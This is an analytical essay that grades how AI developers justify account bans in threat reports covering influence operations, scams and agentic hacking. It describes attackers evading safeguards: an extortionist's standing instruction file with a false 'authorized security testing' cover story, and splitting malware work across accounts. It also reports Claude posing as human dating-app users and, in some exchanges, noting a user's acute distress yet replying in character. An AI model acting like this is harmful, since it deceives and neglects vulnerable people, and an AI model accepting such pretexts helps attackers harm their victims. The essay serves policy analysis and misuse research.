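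If the investigator chose the spam rule, Anthropic could announce that it had banned the man under that rule. The citation would be graded A, and anyone who accepted it would conclude that a named prohibition had been enough. But the published record would not show that the investigator had started with the harm and then looked for a rule that could cover it, using the spam rule as a general harm clause.

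### When a wide reading becomes a stretch

Every rule needs some interpretation, so a wide reading is not a sign of bad faith. One way to check a wide reading is to apply it to customers the developer is happy to serve. For example, a charity might use Claude to help 400 people write to the same council about a library closure. If "spam" means any large number of unwanted letters, it includes the charity's letters too.

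Anthropic would presumably take no action against the charity. If it explained the difference by saying that the man's letters delayed housing benefits, it would be basing its decision on that harm rather than on the meaning of "spam". It would then be stretching the word to enforce a general harm clause that it never wrote.

The text around a rule also limits what the rule covers. Anthropic's ban on denial-of-service attacks comes under a heading about computer and network systems, which excludes an office staffed by people. The rule on civic processes is harder to judge, because its examples all concern voting but its wording could include a records office. Even so, a customer who read it before writing to the council would have had little reason to expect a ban.

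The surveillance rule in the Iranian case is a stronger explanation for the ban. Applying it to software goes somewhat beyond the words "target or track a person". But Anthropic doesn't need to appeal to harm in general to distinguish the Qom unit from other people who write browser extensions. The unit's extension collected people's identities without their consent so that a security agency could monitor them, and the rule forbids non-consensual tracking.

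Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* notes that the 2026 policy now forbids building or improving surveillance tools. The new wording shows that the old text left room for doubt, but it is not necessarily an admission that the old rule did not cover these tools, because companies also spell out rules they already enforce. Anthropic describes most of the 2026 changes as clarifications, although a company that had stretched its old rules would have reason to say the same.

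Because the result can depend on how the named prohibitions are read, it helps to run the strike-out test twice, once with narrow readings and once with wide ones. In the Iranian case the result is the same both times, since the region rule needs very little interpretation. For the man and his letters, under a policy with both a general harm clause and a spam rule, the general clause is decisive only on the narrow reading.

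## Influence operations: which rule was cited

In 2026 OpenAI banned accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to write posts complaining that data centers were pushing up electricity bills. The posts appeared alongside links to real news stories. An American who posted the same complaint and links on X would be taking part in ordinary politics, but these writers were only posing as Americans. People reasonably give more weight to a neighbor's complaint than to one that a foreign government may have paid for, so a false identity can mislead readers even if every fact in the post is correct.

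Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public discourse with the intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people, typically while hiding the activity's origin, sponsorship or coordination. Hidden coordination can mislead people as much as a false nationality can. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Six different X accounts then posted one each. Anyone who saw two of these tweets would have thought two people had independently reached the same opinion.

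The opinions that an influence operation spreads often matter little. A Chinese operation that Nimmo and colleagues named "Uncle Spam" wrote comments both for and against American tariffs. A French agency that Anthropic banned rewrote the same news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. A rule against particular political views would not have covered either operation.

A single request rarely reveals the deception. Someone who asks for ten short comments about tariffs may be a student preparing for a debate. Nimmo and colleagues call many such requests, including translations, a "gray zone" and say that OpenAI looks for patterns of behavior instead. Investigators often match what the model wrote with what later appeared online. In an operation called "Sneer Review", they found that ChatGPT had written 220 comments about a Pakistani activist. The TikTok video attacking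 her displayed 199 comments, so most of the apparent public reaction probably came from the operators.

### Rules against deception

All four companies explicitly prohibited at least part of this conduct, though they categorized it differently. Anthropic's rules on fake personas, reviews and comments date from at least its 2024 policy, well before the bans described in its September 2026 report.

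Since October 29, 2025, OpenAI has banned using its services to deceive people, and it lists impersonation and election interference among the forbidden purposes. Its 2024 policy prohibited users from distributing the model's output to harm others, and listed misleading people as an example of such harm, alongside fraud, spam and harassment. The rules for developers who built products on OpenAI's models were more specific and named disinformation, impersonation and false online engagement, such as fake comments.

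Google's 2024 policy has a rule against misinformation and misrepresentation. Its examples include impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes. Microsoft's 2023 code of conduct prohibited intentionally deceptive content and inauthentic interactions, such as those through fake accounts.

Of these rules, those on fake personas, false engagement and coordinated inauthentic behavior fit influence operations best, because they concern who is speaking and how many people really hold the opinion. A rule against misinformation, by contrast, does not cover a true post under a false name. Impersonation usually means pretending to be a particular person or organization, so a rule against it may not cover an invented person, such as a mother from Ohio. Rules on election interference apply only when an election is involved.

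### What OpenAI gave as its reason

OpenAI described 14 influence cases in four reports between June 2025 and June 2026 but cited no clause for any of them. It gave other information about why it closed the accounts, so the cases still received different grades.

The 2024 bans get a C. They include the five operations from May, an Iranian one from August that the industry calls STORM-2035, and "Stop News", which seemed to be the work of a Russian marketing company. In October 2025, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo and colleagues looked back on the networks the company had banned and stated only that they had "violated our usage policies". The same statement covers "Sponsored Discontent", one of two operations of apparent Chinese origin in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). Axios quoted Nimmo as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had previously found a Chinese influence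 operation publishing long articles in Spanish in Latin America. For the other operation, which concerned surveillance, OpenAI cited a specific prohibition.

The six cases of June 2025 get a B because Nimmo and colleagues cited no rule in the individual accounts but listed covert influence operations in their introduction among the activities that OpenAI works to prevent. The two cases of October 2025 get a B for the same reason. In October, they described covert influence operations, along with scams and hacking, as activities that "may result in society-scale harms". A reader could take this phrase as a reference to OpenAI's general rule against harming others, which was probably still in force. But Nimmo and colleagues used it to explain why OpenAI acts against such operations, and they did not connect it to a rule.

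The February 2026 report contains four influence cases, which are marked D. In one, OpenAI wrote that it had banned an account that "was generating long-form articles and social media content about geopolitics in Africa". This identifies the account but gives no reason for the ban, and any columnist who covers Africa produces similar material. OpenAI describes the deception only later. Many of the articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD holder from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed, and a supposed picture of him also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

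OpenAI was equally brief about the reason in a case from Argentina, in which users in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. They wrote comments for fake accounts and articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets. According to Facebook's transparency settings, some of these pages had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI did not cite a rule, which is easy to overlook because any rule against false engagement would cover this activity.

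The last of the February cases is harder to match with a deception rule. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user later asked for help polishing status reports on this campaign and many others against dissidents. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the public posts it examined. To apply here, a rule against using ChatGPT to deceive people would have to cover reports about deception carried out with other tools. That reading seems fair when the reports help run the operation, but it is broader than a rule against writing fake comments. OpenAI could also have relied on its restriction on access from China if the user was there.

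In its June 2025 and February 2026 reports, OpenAI ended each case study on a scam network by stating that its policies "strictly prohibit" using its tools' output for fraud or scams. It added no equivalent sentence about influence operations, perhaps because it thought the label "covert influence operation" already described an offense. Researchers and social media companies that work on the subject know the term, but a ChatGPT user who wants to know what is forbidden would have to find the matching rule on their own.

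### The June 2026 report

OpenAI's June 2026 report is a good test of the deception principle because much of the material resembled ordinary political argument. OpenAI called the two groups of accounts in the report "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs".

The Data Center Bandwagon operators asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, to write English comments saying that data centers and AI had increased demand for electricity and that ordinary households were paying for it. They also requested comic strips about a power grid operator's auction prices, based on reporting in a legitimate regional newspaper. X accounts that OpenAI considered probably inauthentic posted the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators had exploited existing public concerns, and it called the wider debate legitimate.

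The same operators also wrote for Chinese people living abroad. Some of their invented personas were Chinese immigrants in the United States, such as students, mothers, clerks and investors. Using these personas, they messaged a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. They also asked for insults against Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. They had ChatGPT edit a work report that recommended building believable everyday personas on Facebook, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that the platform would not notice the coordination.

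The Tech and Tariffs operators criticized American trade and technology policy. They asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but nothing that referred to China or Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. The group also produced comments in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. It repeated antisemitic claims and harassed dissidents. In one request, it asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing the data but none on collecting it.

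These accounts broke several rules, but OpenAI did not name a clause of its usage policy. It wrote that it banned them "after they used our models in support of apparent covert influence operations". Both cases get a B because OpenAI gave the conduct as the reason. It also mentioned its restriction on access from China, but did not present the operators' location as the reason for the ban.

Citing a rule would have been especially useful here because OpenAI had an interest in the debate. It needs data centers, and it described American AI infrastructure as a foundation of the country's technological leadership. OpenAI also linked the Tech and Tariffs accounts to a network on X whose members claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. It called these claims entirely false and found that its models had written none of them. Its evidence for the link was that accounts in this network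 repeatedly amplified the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and that accounts from both groups once quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours.

A suspicious reader might therefore wonder whether OpenAI had banned people for criticizing it. The evidence of false identities is a good answer, but OpenAI could have made that answer explicit by citing its rule against deception. Citing the rule would also have made clear to American critics of data centers that they could use ChatGPT to help express their own views under their own names.

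### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic cites no clause of its Usage Policy in any of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report. But it writes in the chapter's introduction that "once we identify an operation, we ban the accounts involved". This statement and Anthropic's definition of an influence operation together give the conduct as the reason for each ban, so the nine cases get a B.

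Most of the influence operations involve false identities of a kind the older rules clearly covered. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic wrote material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, and passed it off as the work of Central African journalists. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". In Malaysia, an Istanbul company offered a political influence platform with about a thousand fake X accounts. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

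A network that Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK impersonated a real activist. It had Claude study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, then used Claude to talk to his contacts in his name. Three accounts working for Iranian state propaganda bodies hid their role in a similar way. One user wrote that the job of cultural attachés should be "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the stories they spread.

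In Bangladesh, a single operator switched between 29 Claude accounts and generated at least 300 fake news stories supporting the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The false content would have been enough for a ban under a misinformation rule, even if the operator had published the stories under their own name.

Anthropic linked an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and copied the identity of a real Swiss organization, both of which are easy to classify. The old rules were less clear about another activity. The user wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and made sure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. If the speakers were real people who agreed with every word, there would have been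 no fake persona, but listeners would still have been wrong about whose message they were hearing. Anthropic's November 2026 policy expressly covers hidden sponsorship, while an investigator using the older text would have had to rely on broader language about misleading people. Because of the fake accounts, Anthropic did not need to decide whether that language covered the testimony.

Another case in the September report shows that Anthropic could have been more specific. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The user had also prepared more than 255 artificial social media accounts. Anthropic put this case in its surveillance chapter and cited both its surveillance rules and its "prohibition on coordinated inauthentic behavior". It did not cite that prohibition in the case of the Istanbul company, which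 was running a thousand fake accounts.

Anthropic's first threat report, in 2025, covered another operation that sold political influence to clients. Its operators used Claude to write material and to decide when their fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Anthropic later described it as a "commercial influence-as-a-service network", a term for its business that does not indicate which rule it broke. According to Nimmo and colleagues, the same actor was behind "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024.

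Google's findings are harder to assess because it has usually grouped them by country and task. In its January 2025 analysis, Google attributed about three-quarters of influence groups' use of Gemini to Iranian actors. These groups used Gemini for research, drafting and translation, and to look for ways to reach more people. Such totals help show what propagandists want from a model, but they do not include a reason for closing any particular account.

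### Retail brands, state broadcasters and an advertising agency

The Kenyan operator Anthropic found after a tip from OpenAI produced tweets in batches of exactly 50. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The operator also used the same template, word for word, for retail brands, turning a promotional message into supposedly independent tweets with a link in every fifth one.

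If the violation is deceiving people about who is speaking, the retail tweets were as bad as the political ones. Anthropic's 2024 rules on fake reviews and comments made no exception for shops. Yet Anthropic treated the commercial content mainly as evidence of how the operator worked, and OpenAI did the same with marketing material from Stop News and from a Philippine firm. These cases don't show whether either company would ban someone who only wrote fake praise for a supermarket. If they would not, the political subject matters more to enforcement than the wording of the rules suggests. The companies may give priority to deception that could affect an election, which is a sensible use of investigators' time.

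Russian state media present the opposite difficulty, because their political purpose is obvious but there may be no deception. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users wrote for outlets such as Sputnik and RT. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread invented and defamatory claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 parliamentary election. The same story would appear in several outlets, which made them seem to confirm one another. Another user, a contractor who wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service, also supplied content to a supposedly independent Telegram channel. Rules against misinformation and against hiding the origin of content cover both cases.

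The case of an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet is harder. The employee used Claude to write headlines, captions and voiceover scripts from Russian newswires and from material supplied by the foreign intelligence service and the Defence Ministry, and at least one item aired. Viewers of a Russian state channel can know who is broadcasting the news, even if it is slanted. Anthropic says the four users tried to conceal their identities, but it does not say that this employee hid the broadcaster's identity from its audience.

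Anthropic could still call this an influence operation, because under its definition such operations only "typically" conceal their origin. That definition is not a rule in the Usage Policy, however. If the scripts contained no deliberate falsehoods, the strongest basis for closing the account would be the region rule, which also applies to organizations under Russian control, but Anthropic did not cite it.

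The Rybar case was similarly mixed. Some material appeared on Rybar's own branded channels, including a Telegram channel with about 1.4 million subscribers, and some on accounts with no declared connection to it. Only the undeclared accounts fit the label "covert". The main user also asked for help with proposals for election interference in Africa, at a cost of up to $600,000 a year, so OpenAI did not have to decide whether openly branded propaganda would have been enough for a ban.

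The French agency, LKM Company, had no known state sponsor and no consistent political position. It ran about 70 fake news sites, each with its own X account, and used more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. Claude wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. In September 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each audience. Anthropic suspected that one or more clients had a stake in that conflict but could not identify them.

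An advertising agency may legally write political articles for clients, and many of LKM's articles began as accurate reporting by other journalists. Anthropic offers Claude in France, so it could not have based the ban on location. But the agency signed articles with the names of reporters who did not exist and presented its sites as independent local newsrooms. The 2024 rule against misleading personas covers both practices, and Anthropic can apply it without finding out who paid or showing that a particular article was false. Of the three hard cases, this one depends most on deception, and the named rule handles it well.

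### Would the bans stand without a general harm clause?

The table covers OpenAI's influence cases up to June 2026 and Anthropic's from September 2026. It also includes the surveillance platform, because that is where Anthropic cited its rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior.

| Cases | Cited ground | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, operations reported in 2024 | Violated "our usage policies", stated in October 2025 | C |
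| OpenAI, Sponsored Discontent, February 2025 | The same general statement | C |
| OpenAI, six cases, June 2025 | Covert influence operations, listed as an activity it prevents | B |
| OpenAI, Stop News and "Nine—emdash Line", October 2025 | Covert influence operations, listed as an activity it prevents | B |
| OpenAI, four cases, February 2026 | None | D |
| OpenAI, Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | Use of its models in support of covert influence operations | B |
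| Anthropic, nine cases, September 2026 | Identification as an influence operation | B |
| Anthropic, surveillance platform with fake accounts, June 2026 | Prohibitions on surveillance and coordinated inauthentic behavior | A |

The difference between a B and a D in this table is often one sentence in an introduction, so it is weak evidence of how carefully a company made its decision.

The strike-out test (whether any other rule would have supported a ban) gives a clearer result. A general harm clause cannot have decided Anthropic's nine bans, because Anthropic's policy did not contain one. The same is probably true of every case in OpenAI's two 2026 reports in the table, since OpenAI dropped its general rule for adults in October 2025. Many of the operations in OpenAI's earlier cases came from China, Russia or Iran, where OpenAI does not offer its services, so the access rule would have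 supported bans on operators who connected from there.

The operation "High Five" is the best candidate for a ban that depended on a general clause. Nimmo and colleagues linked it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The company's staff generated thousands of short comments, many praising President Marcos, for accounts on TikTok and Facebook. The TikTok accounts typically had ten followers or fewer. OpenAI may have needed a general clause because its services are available in the Philippines, and favorable comments about a president are neither fraudulent nor obviously illegal.

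OpenAI did not say which rule it used to ban High Five, and which rule it needed depends on how one reads the 2024 policy. If the developers' rule against false online engagement also applied to people who typed requests into ChatGPT, that named prohibition would have been enough. If it applied only to people who built products, the ban may have depended on a general harm clause, the rule against distributing output to harm others. But that clause gave misleading people as an example, so even then High Five did not involve an unlisted harm.

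A general harm clause would also have been an awkward basis for many of these bans, because the operations did so little measurable harm. OpenAI found no evidence that either campaign in its June 2026 report had spread beyond its own activity. When STORM-2035 returned in 2025, its typical tweet had between 150 and 350 views and no likes. Anthropic concluded that the Kenyan tweets had not reached or influenced any real people. To cite harm, an investigator would have had to argue that the posts might have done damage with a larger audience. To cite a rule against deception, the investigator only had to show that the operators had set out to mislead people about who was speaking.

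## Scams and cyber operations: new methods under existing rules

A rule against fraud concerns what a swindler does to a victim, regardless of the tools used. It covers swindlers in Cambodian scam centers who use ChatGPT to chat with people whose languages they don't speak, just as it covers the letters and telegrams that swindlers used in the nineteenth century.

A rule against a harm therefore still applies when someone causes that harm by a new method. Readers of threat reports can easily mistake a new method for an unlisted harm, because companies tend to publish their most novel cases. Using a team of AI agents to break into a dozen organizations is new, but a rule against breaking into computers already forbids it. A developer needs a general harm clause only when no specific rule covers the harm itself.

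An existing rule is less likely to cover new methods if it names a specific one. A ban on "phishing emails" would not cover a scammer who phones the victim using a clone of a relative's voice, even though the victim loses the same money. A developer can avoid this problem by banning fraud and mentioning emails only as an example.

### OpenAI's rule against fraud

OpenAI has been more open about scams than about influence operations. In its February 2025 report, three of the eight cases include the statement that OpenAI's policies "strictly prohibit use of output from our tools for fraud or scams".

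One of the three was a romance scam. The operators, probably in Cambodia, posed as young women and replied to social media posts, often about golf, by men over 40. They moved the conversation to a private messaging app, became affectionate, and eventually urged the men to put money into a trading app. They told anyone who tried to withdraw his profits that he had to pay a fee first. Another was a "task" scam, in which victims thought they had well-paid remote jobs writing five-star reviews for luxury brands. They had to pay an "activation fee" to collect wages that did not exist. In both cases the scammers used ChatGPT largely for translation.

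OpenAI cited the same rule in June 2025 for "Wrong Number", a task scam that sent job offers to random British phone numbers. The scammers offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, while Nimmo and colleagues found online sellers who charged less than $10 for 1,000 likes.

The phrase "use of output" suggests that OpenAI had in mind its 2024 rule against distributing output to harm others, which gave fraud as an example. If so, OpenAI was citing a general harm clause for a harm the clause named. OpenAI repeated the sentence almost word for word in February 2026, four months after it had replaced the general rule with a list of forbidden purposes that includes fraud. It therefore seems to have relied on a different clause each time. The change made no practical difference for ordinary scams.

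Both scams in the February 2026 report fit the fraud rule easily. In "Date Bait", a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis advertised to Indonesian men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where human operators pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI considered this mix of automated and manual work unusual. At least one user in the operation gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

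The victims in the other case, "False Witness", had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms, promised to recover the losses and asked for a 15% "service fee" in advance. They used ChatGPT to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. They also impersonated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where a victim might have reported the first scam.

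In October 2025, OpenAI published a case study of scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. In *Scam operations* (2025), a web version of the case study, the company wrote that it bans people who misuse its models "to deceive and defraud people".

### When the fake employee does the work

The third February 2025 case in which OpenAI cited its fraud rule involved fake job applicants who used ChatGPT to invent résumés and references and to answer questions during interviews. After they appeared to have found work, they used it to write code and to think of excuses for avoiding video calls. They also looked for people willing to keep a company laptop at home, so that an employee elsewhere could appear to be in the United States. The activity resembled schemes that other companies had linked to North Korea.

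By June the same kind of operation had become more automated, with software that tailored résumés to job advertisements. There were also signs that operators in Africa were posing as applicants. OpenAI cited no rule this time, but it called the activity "a deceptive operation" and listed deceptive employment schemes among the abuses it had disrupted. This case is therefore graded B, rather than A like the February case. There is no sign that OpenAI had changed its mind about the conduct, and it is more likely that someone left out a standard sentence.

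These schemes are less obviously fraud than a romance scam, because the employer may get working software for its money. But the employer agreed to pay a person with a particular history, and that person did not exist. OpenAI's reports link to American indictments over schemes of this kind. The employer may also have misjudged the worker's skill. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described North Korean remote workers who seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude.

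OpenAI could not determine the location or nationality of the users in its two cases, so it would have had trouble showing that they broke its access rules. It did, however, have the invented résumés in its own records.

### Paid conversation with undisclosed bots

In April 2026 Anthropic discovered a dating business that is harder to classify. An app studio in China, which Anthropic labeled GTG-15001, had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as most of the people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or at most 94 per person on average.

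The studio advertised its service as fully human. Users in the United States swiped through profiles, about three-quarters of them run by bots, and bought in-app coins to keep chatting. The other profiles belonged to gig workers, whom the studio paid to do what Claude could not, such as live video calls. Even these workers usually chose from replies suggested by another company's model. The operators instructed the personas never to admit they were automated, and they tracked users who had begun to suspect it.

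Anthropic described the case in its chapter on scams and fraud but did not cite a fraud rule. It wrote that the studio had used Chinese resellers of AI access to get around Anthropic's "Supported Regions and Usage Policies", and reported the ban in the next sentence. The only specific rule it names there is about location, so the citation is marked A for the access rule. Anthropic may have cited this rule because of how it finds such accounts. Most of them belonged to networks that resell Claude, which it often shuts down through broader enforcement against account abuse.

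If the studio had been in Canada, Anthropic would have needed another rule, most obviously the one against fraud. The studio could reply that its customers paid for conversation and received it. Companion apps openly sell conversation with AI, and some people enjoy them. The studio's customers also didn't have to send money to a fictitious girlfriend, as the men in OpenAI's romance cases did.

This defense is weak because the studio lied about the main thing it was selling. A person who pays to talk on a dating app is usually paying for the chance to meet someone, and three-quarters of these profiles offered no such chance. The studio also invented likes and profile visitors to keep people interested. "Fraud" in its ordinary sense covers taking money through lies like these. This reading is not too broad, since it would exclude an honest companion app, whose customers know what they are buying.

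The answer would be less certain if the studio's terms of service had said that some profiles were "for entertainment", because a lawyer might then argue that users had agreed to talk to bots. But Anthropic's rule against misleading fake personas would still cover a profile of a woman who does not exist, so a general harm clause would add nothing.

For some users, losing money may not have been the worst harm. A few told the personas about a serious illness or acute distress. In some of these exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character. The rules on fraud and fake personas would not have applied if the studio had disclosed the bots and charged nothing, even if lonely people had still come to depend on them and suffered as a result. That kind of harm would test a general clause better than anything the studio did.

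### Hackers who delegate the work

The cyber cases are similar, but the change in method is larger. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortionist who had used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, against possibly 17 or more organizations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The extortionist stole files and threatened to publish them. Claude helped with the break-ins, worked out from the victims' finances how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that generally demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

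One person could now do what had taken a team, but threatening to publish stolen files unless the victim pays is still extortion. Anthropic wrote that it had "banned the accounts associated with this operation". It did not name a rule or give any other reason for the bans, so the case gets a D.

That November, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which the agent had more independence. The group behind it, GTG-1002, compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the group set up Claude Code to carry out long stretches of the attack and decide for itself what to do next.

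By September 2026 Anthropic was seeing this way of working among criminals, activists and spies. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

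The same report describes a single activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, who targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Records stolen from one campaign platform included about 140,000 entries with users' political opinions. The activist combined the stolen data with older leaks and published an anonymous site where anyone could look up people connected to a particular political movement.

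This is the cyber case closest to a new kind of harm, since few individuals could previously have built such a search engine. But people were exposing their opponents' private details long before AI made it easier. A rule against hacking covers the theft, and a privacy rule covers the site.

Anthropic described the attacks in this chapter as "familiar". It wrote that none depended on a technique that defenders had never seen, and that the change was in the cost of the labor. The company did not connect this to its policies, but it helps explain why existing rules were sufficient. Anthropic named no rule for these cases, and they get a D, like the Russian group GTG-20006 in the same chapter.

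OpenAI's cyber cases are slightly better documented. In February 2025 it banned accounts that it tentatively linked to North Korean hackers, who wanted help with intrusion tools and seemed interested in cryptocurrency. In June it banned a Russian speaker who had hidden password-stealing malware in a copy of a popular gaming tool, in an operation it called "ScopeCreep". It also banned accounts tied to two Chinese groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. OpenAI cited no rule for any of these bans, but the introductions to both reports list "malicious cyber activity" among the things the company works to prevent, which is enough for a B. The February list also includes covert influence operations, so Sponsored Discontent gets a B too, rather than the C that OpenAI's later general statement would give it.

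Google said it had disabled accounts in some of the campaigns it described, but it did not give a reason. The bans get a D based on that statement alone.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Over a year, Anthropic closed 832 accounts under the "cyber-related parts" of its policy, the largest set of cyber bans with stated grounds. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied what the users had done.

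For each account, the researchers summarized what the user had done, identified the techniques, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods that security teams use as a common vocabulary. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are broad stages or aims of an attack.

Most users wanted help with preparation. About 67% developed malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. Guru and colleagues gave every user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Those 54 accounts averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, though better detection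 may explain part of the increase.

The number of techniques a user employed was a poor measure of how dangerous they were. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. It was dangerous because its agent linked the steps of an attack and chose the next one without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that coordinates a whole attack, changes course on its own or carries out commands with no human involved. Guru and colleagues want MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, to add categories for such behavior.

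A usage policy can cover an attack method that is missing from ATT&CK. ATT&CK is a catalogue of how attackers work, so it needs a new entry when they find a new method, while a usage policy sets out what customers may not do. Someone who deploys an agent against a ministry's network is using Claude to break into the ministry, even if the agent picks the route. In the September 2026 cases, people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results, so there was little doubt about who was responsible.

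The study is weaker evidence on whether unlisted harms exist. Guru and colleagues selected accounts they knew enough about to match with ATT&CK. Every observation fitted an ATT&CK category, but an account involving a strange new harm might never have entered the sample. The researchers also anonymized the accounts, so readers cannot tell whether the extortionist of August 2025 is among them. If that account is in the sample, its ban would get a B instead of a D.

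The researchers give a more useful example for testing the rules when they explain their score. An inexperienced user playing with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread from computer to computer. The user intends no harm and nobody has been harmed, but the score would still register a concern because the model has created something dangerous.

Whether Anthropic could ban this user depends on the wording of its rules. A rule against creating malware for any purpose might apply, but not one that only covers creating it to attack someone. Guru and colleagues want the system to notice such cases so that Anthropic can add safeguards. They do not suggest a ban, and safeguards seem a better response to an accident. A high risk score may be a good reason to investigate an account, but it does not show that the user broke a rule.

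### When security research looks like an attack

Companies hire security testers to break into their systems and report what they find. The testers look for weak points, write code that exploits them and try to avoid detection, much as criminals do. Critics of cyber rules can therefore object that the rules would ban testers if read strictly and let criminals through if read leniently. On this view, a developer that bans only the criminals must rely on some judgment about harm that its rules don't contain.

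In two cases, attackers presented their crimes as legitimate security work. The extortionist of August 2025 kept a file of standing instructions for Claude that included a cover story about authorized security testing for companies with support contracts. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected "bug bounties", the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

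GTG-10007, a group in the Chinese city of Changsha, is even harder to tell apart from legitimate researchers. Two of its members were undergraduates at a school of computing, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The group used AI agents to search security products for unknown flaws and confirmed its findings in its own lab, as many respectable researchers do.

But the group also tried to use exploits against government organizations' equipment. It took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Nothing suggests that the owners of these systems had agreed. The owner's permission distinguishes security testing from a break-in, but a model often cannot verify that permission from a conversation.

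Nimmo and colleagues put modifying code in the same "gray zone" as translation, so here too OpenAI looks for patterns of behavior. The person behind ScopeCreep tried to hide the pattern by using each account for one conversation about one small improvement. The researchers still connected the accounts and saw that someone was building malware and the system to control it.

Anthropic relies on context too, but it has begun to sort requests and users in advance. Guru and colleagues explain that software on its most capable models blocks some activities outright, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. For higher-risk work that defenders also need, Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program, through which approved security professionals may make requests that other customers cannot.

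This is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, although it burdens independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them. It also answers much of the objection. A developer that treats two identical requests differently because one customer has permission is checking whether the known rule about harm applies, not applying a secret one.

A general harm clause would not make it easier to tell authorized testing from an attack. To decide whether a scan of someone's network is harmful, an investigator would still need to know whether the owner had agreed to it, and that information is missing. Under a clause against anything that *could* cause harm, the investigator would not need to know this, but the clause would also forbid authorized testing.

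### Grades and the strike-out test

The table uses the same grades as before, from A for a named rule to D for no ground.

| Cases | Cited ground | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, romance scam, task scam and fake job applicants, February 2025 | Prohibition on using output for fraud or scams | A |
| OpenAI, hackers linked to North Korea, February 2025 | Malicious cyber activity, listed as something it prevents | B |
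| OpenAI, Wrong Number, June 2025 | Prohibition on using output for fraud or scams | A |
| OpenAI, fake job applicants, June 2025 | Deceptive employment schemes, listed as an abuse | B |
| OpenAI, ScopeCreep and the two Chinese groups, June 2025 | Malicious cyber activity, listed as something it prevents | B |
| OpenAI, scam networks, October 2025 | Misuse of its models to deceive and defraud people | B |
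| OpenAI, Date Bait and False Witness, February 2026 | Prohibition on using output for fraud or scams | A |
| Anthropic, extortionist, August 2025 | None | D |
| Anthropic, 832 accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | "Cyber-related parts" of its Usage Policy | B |
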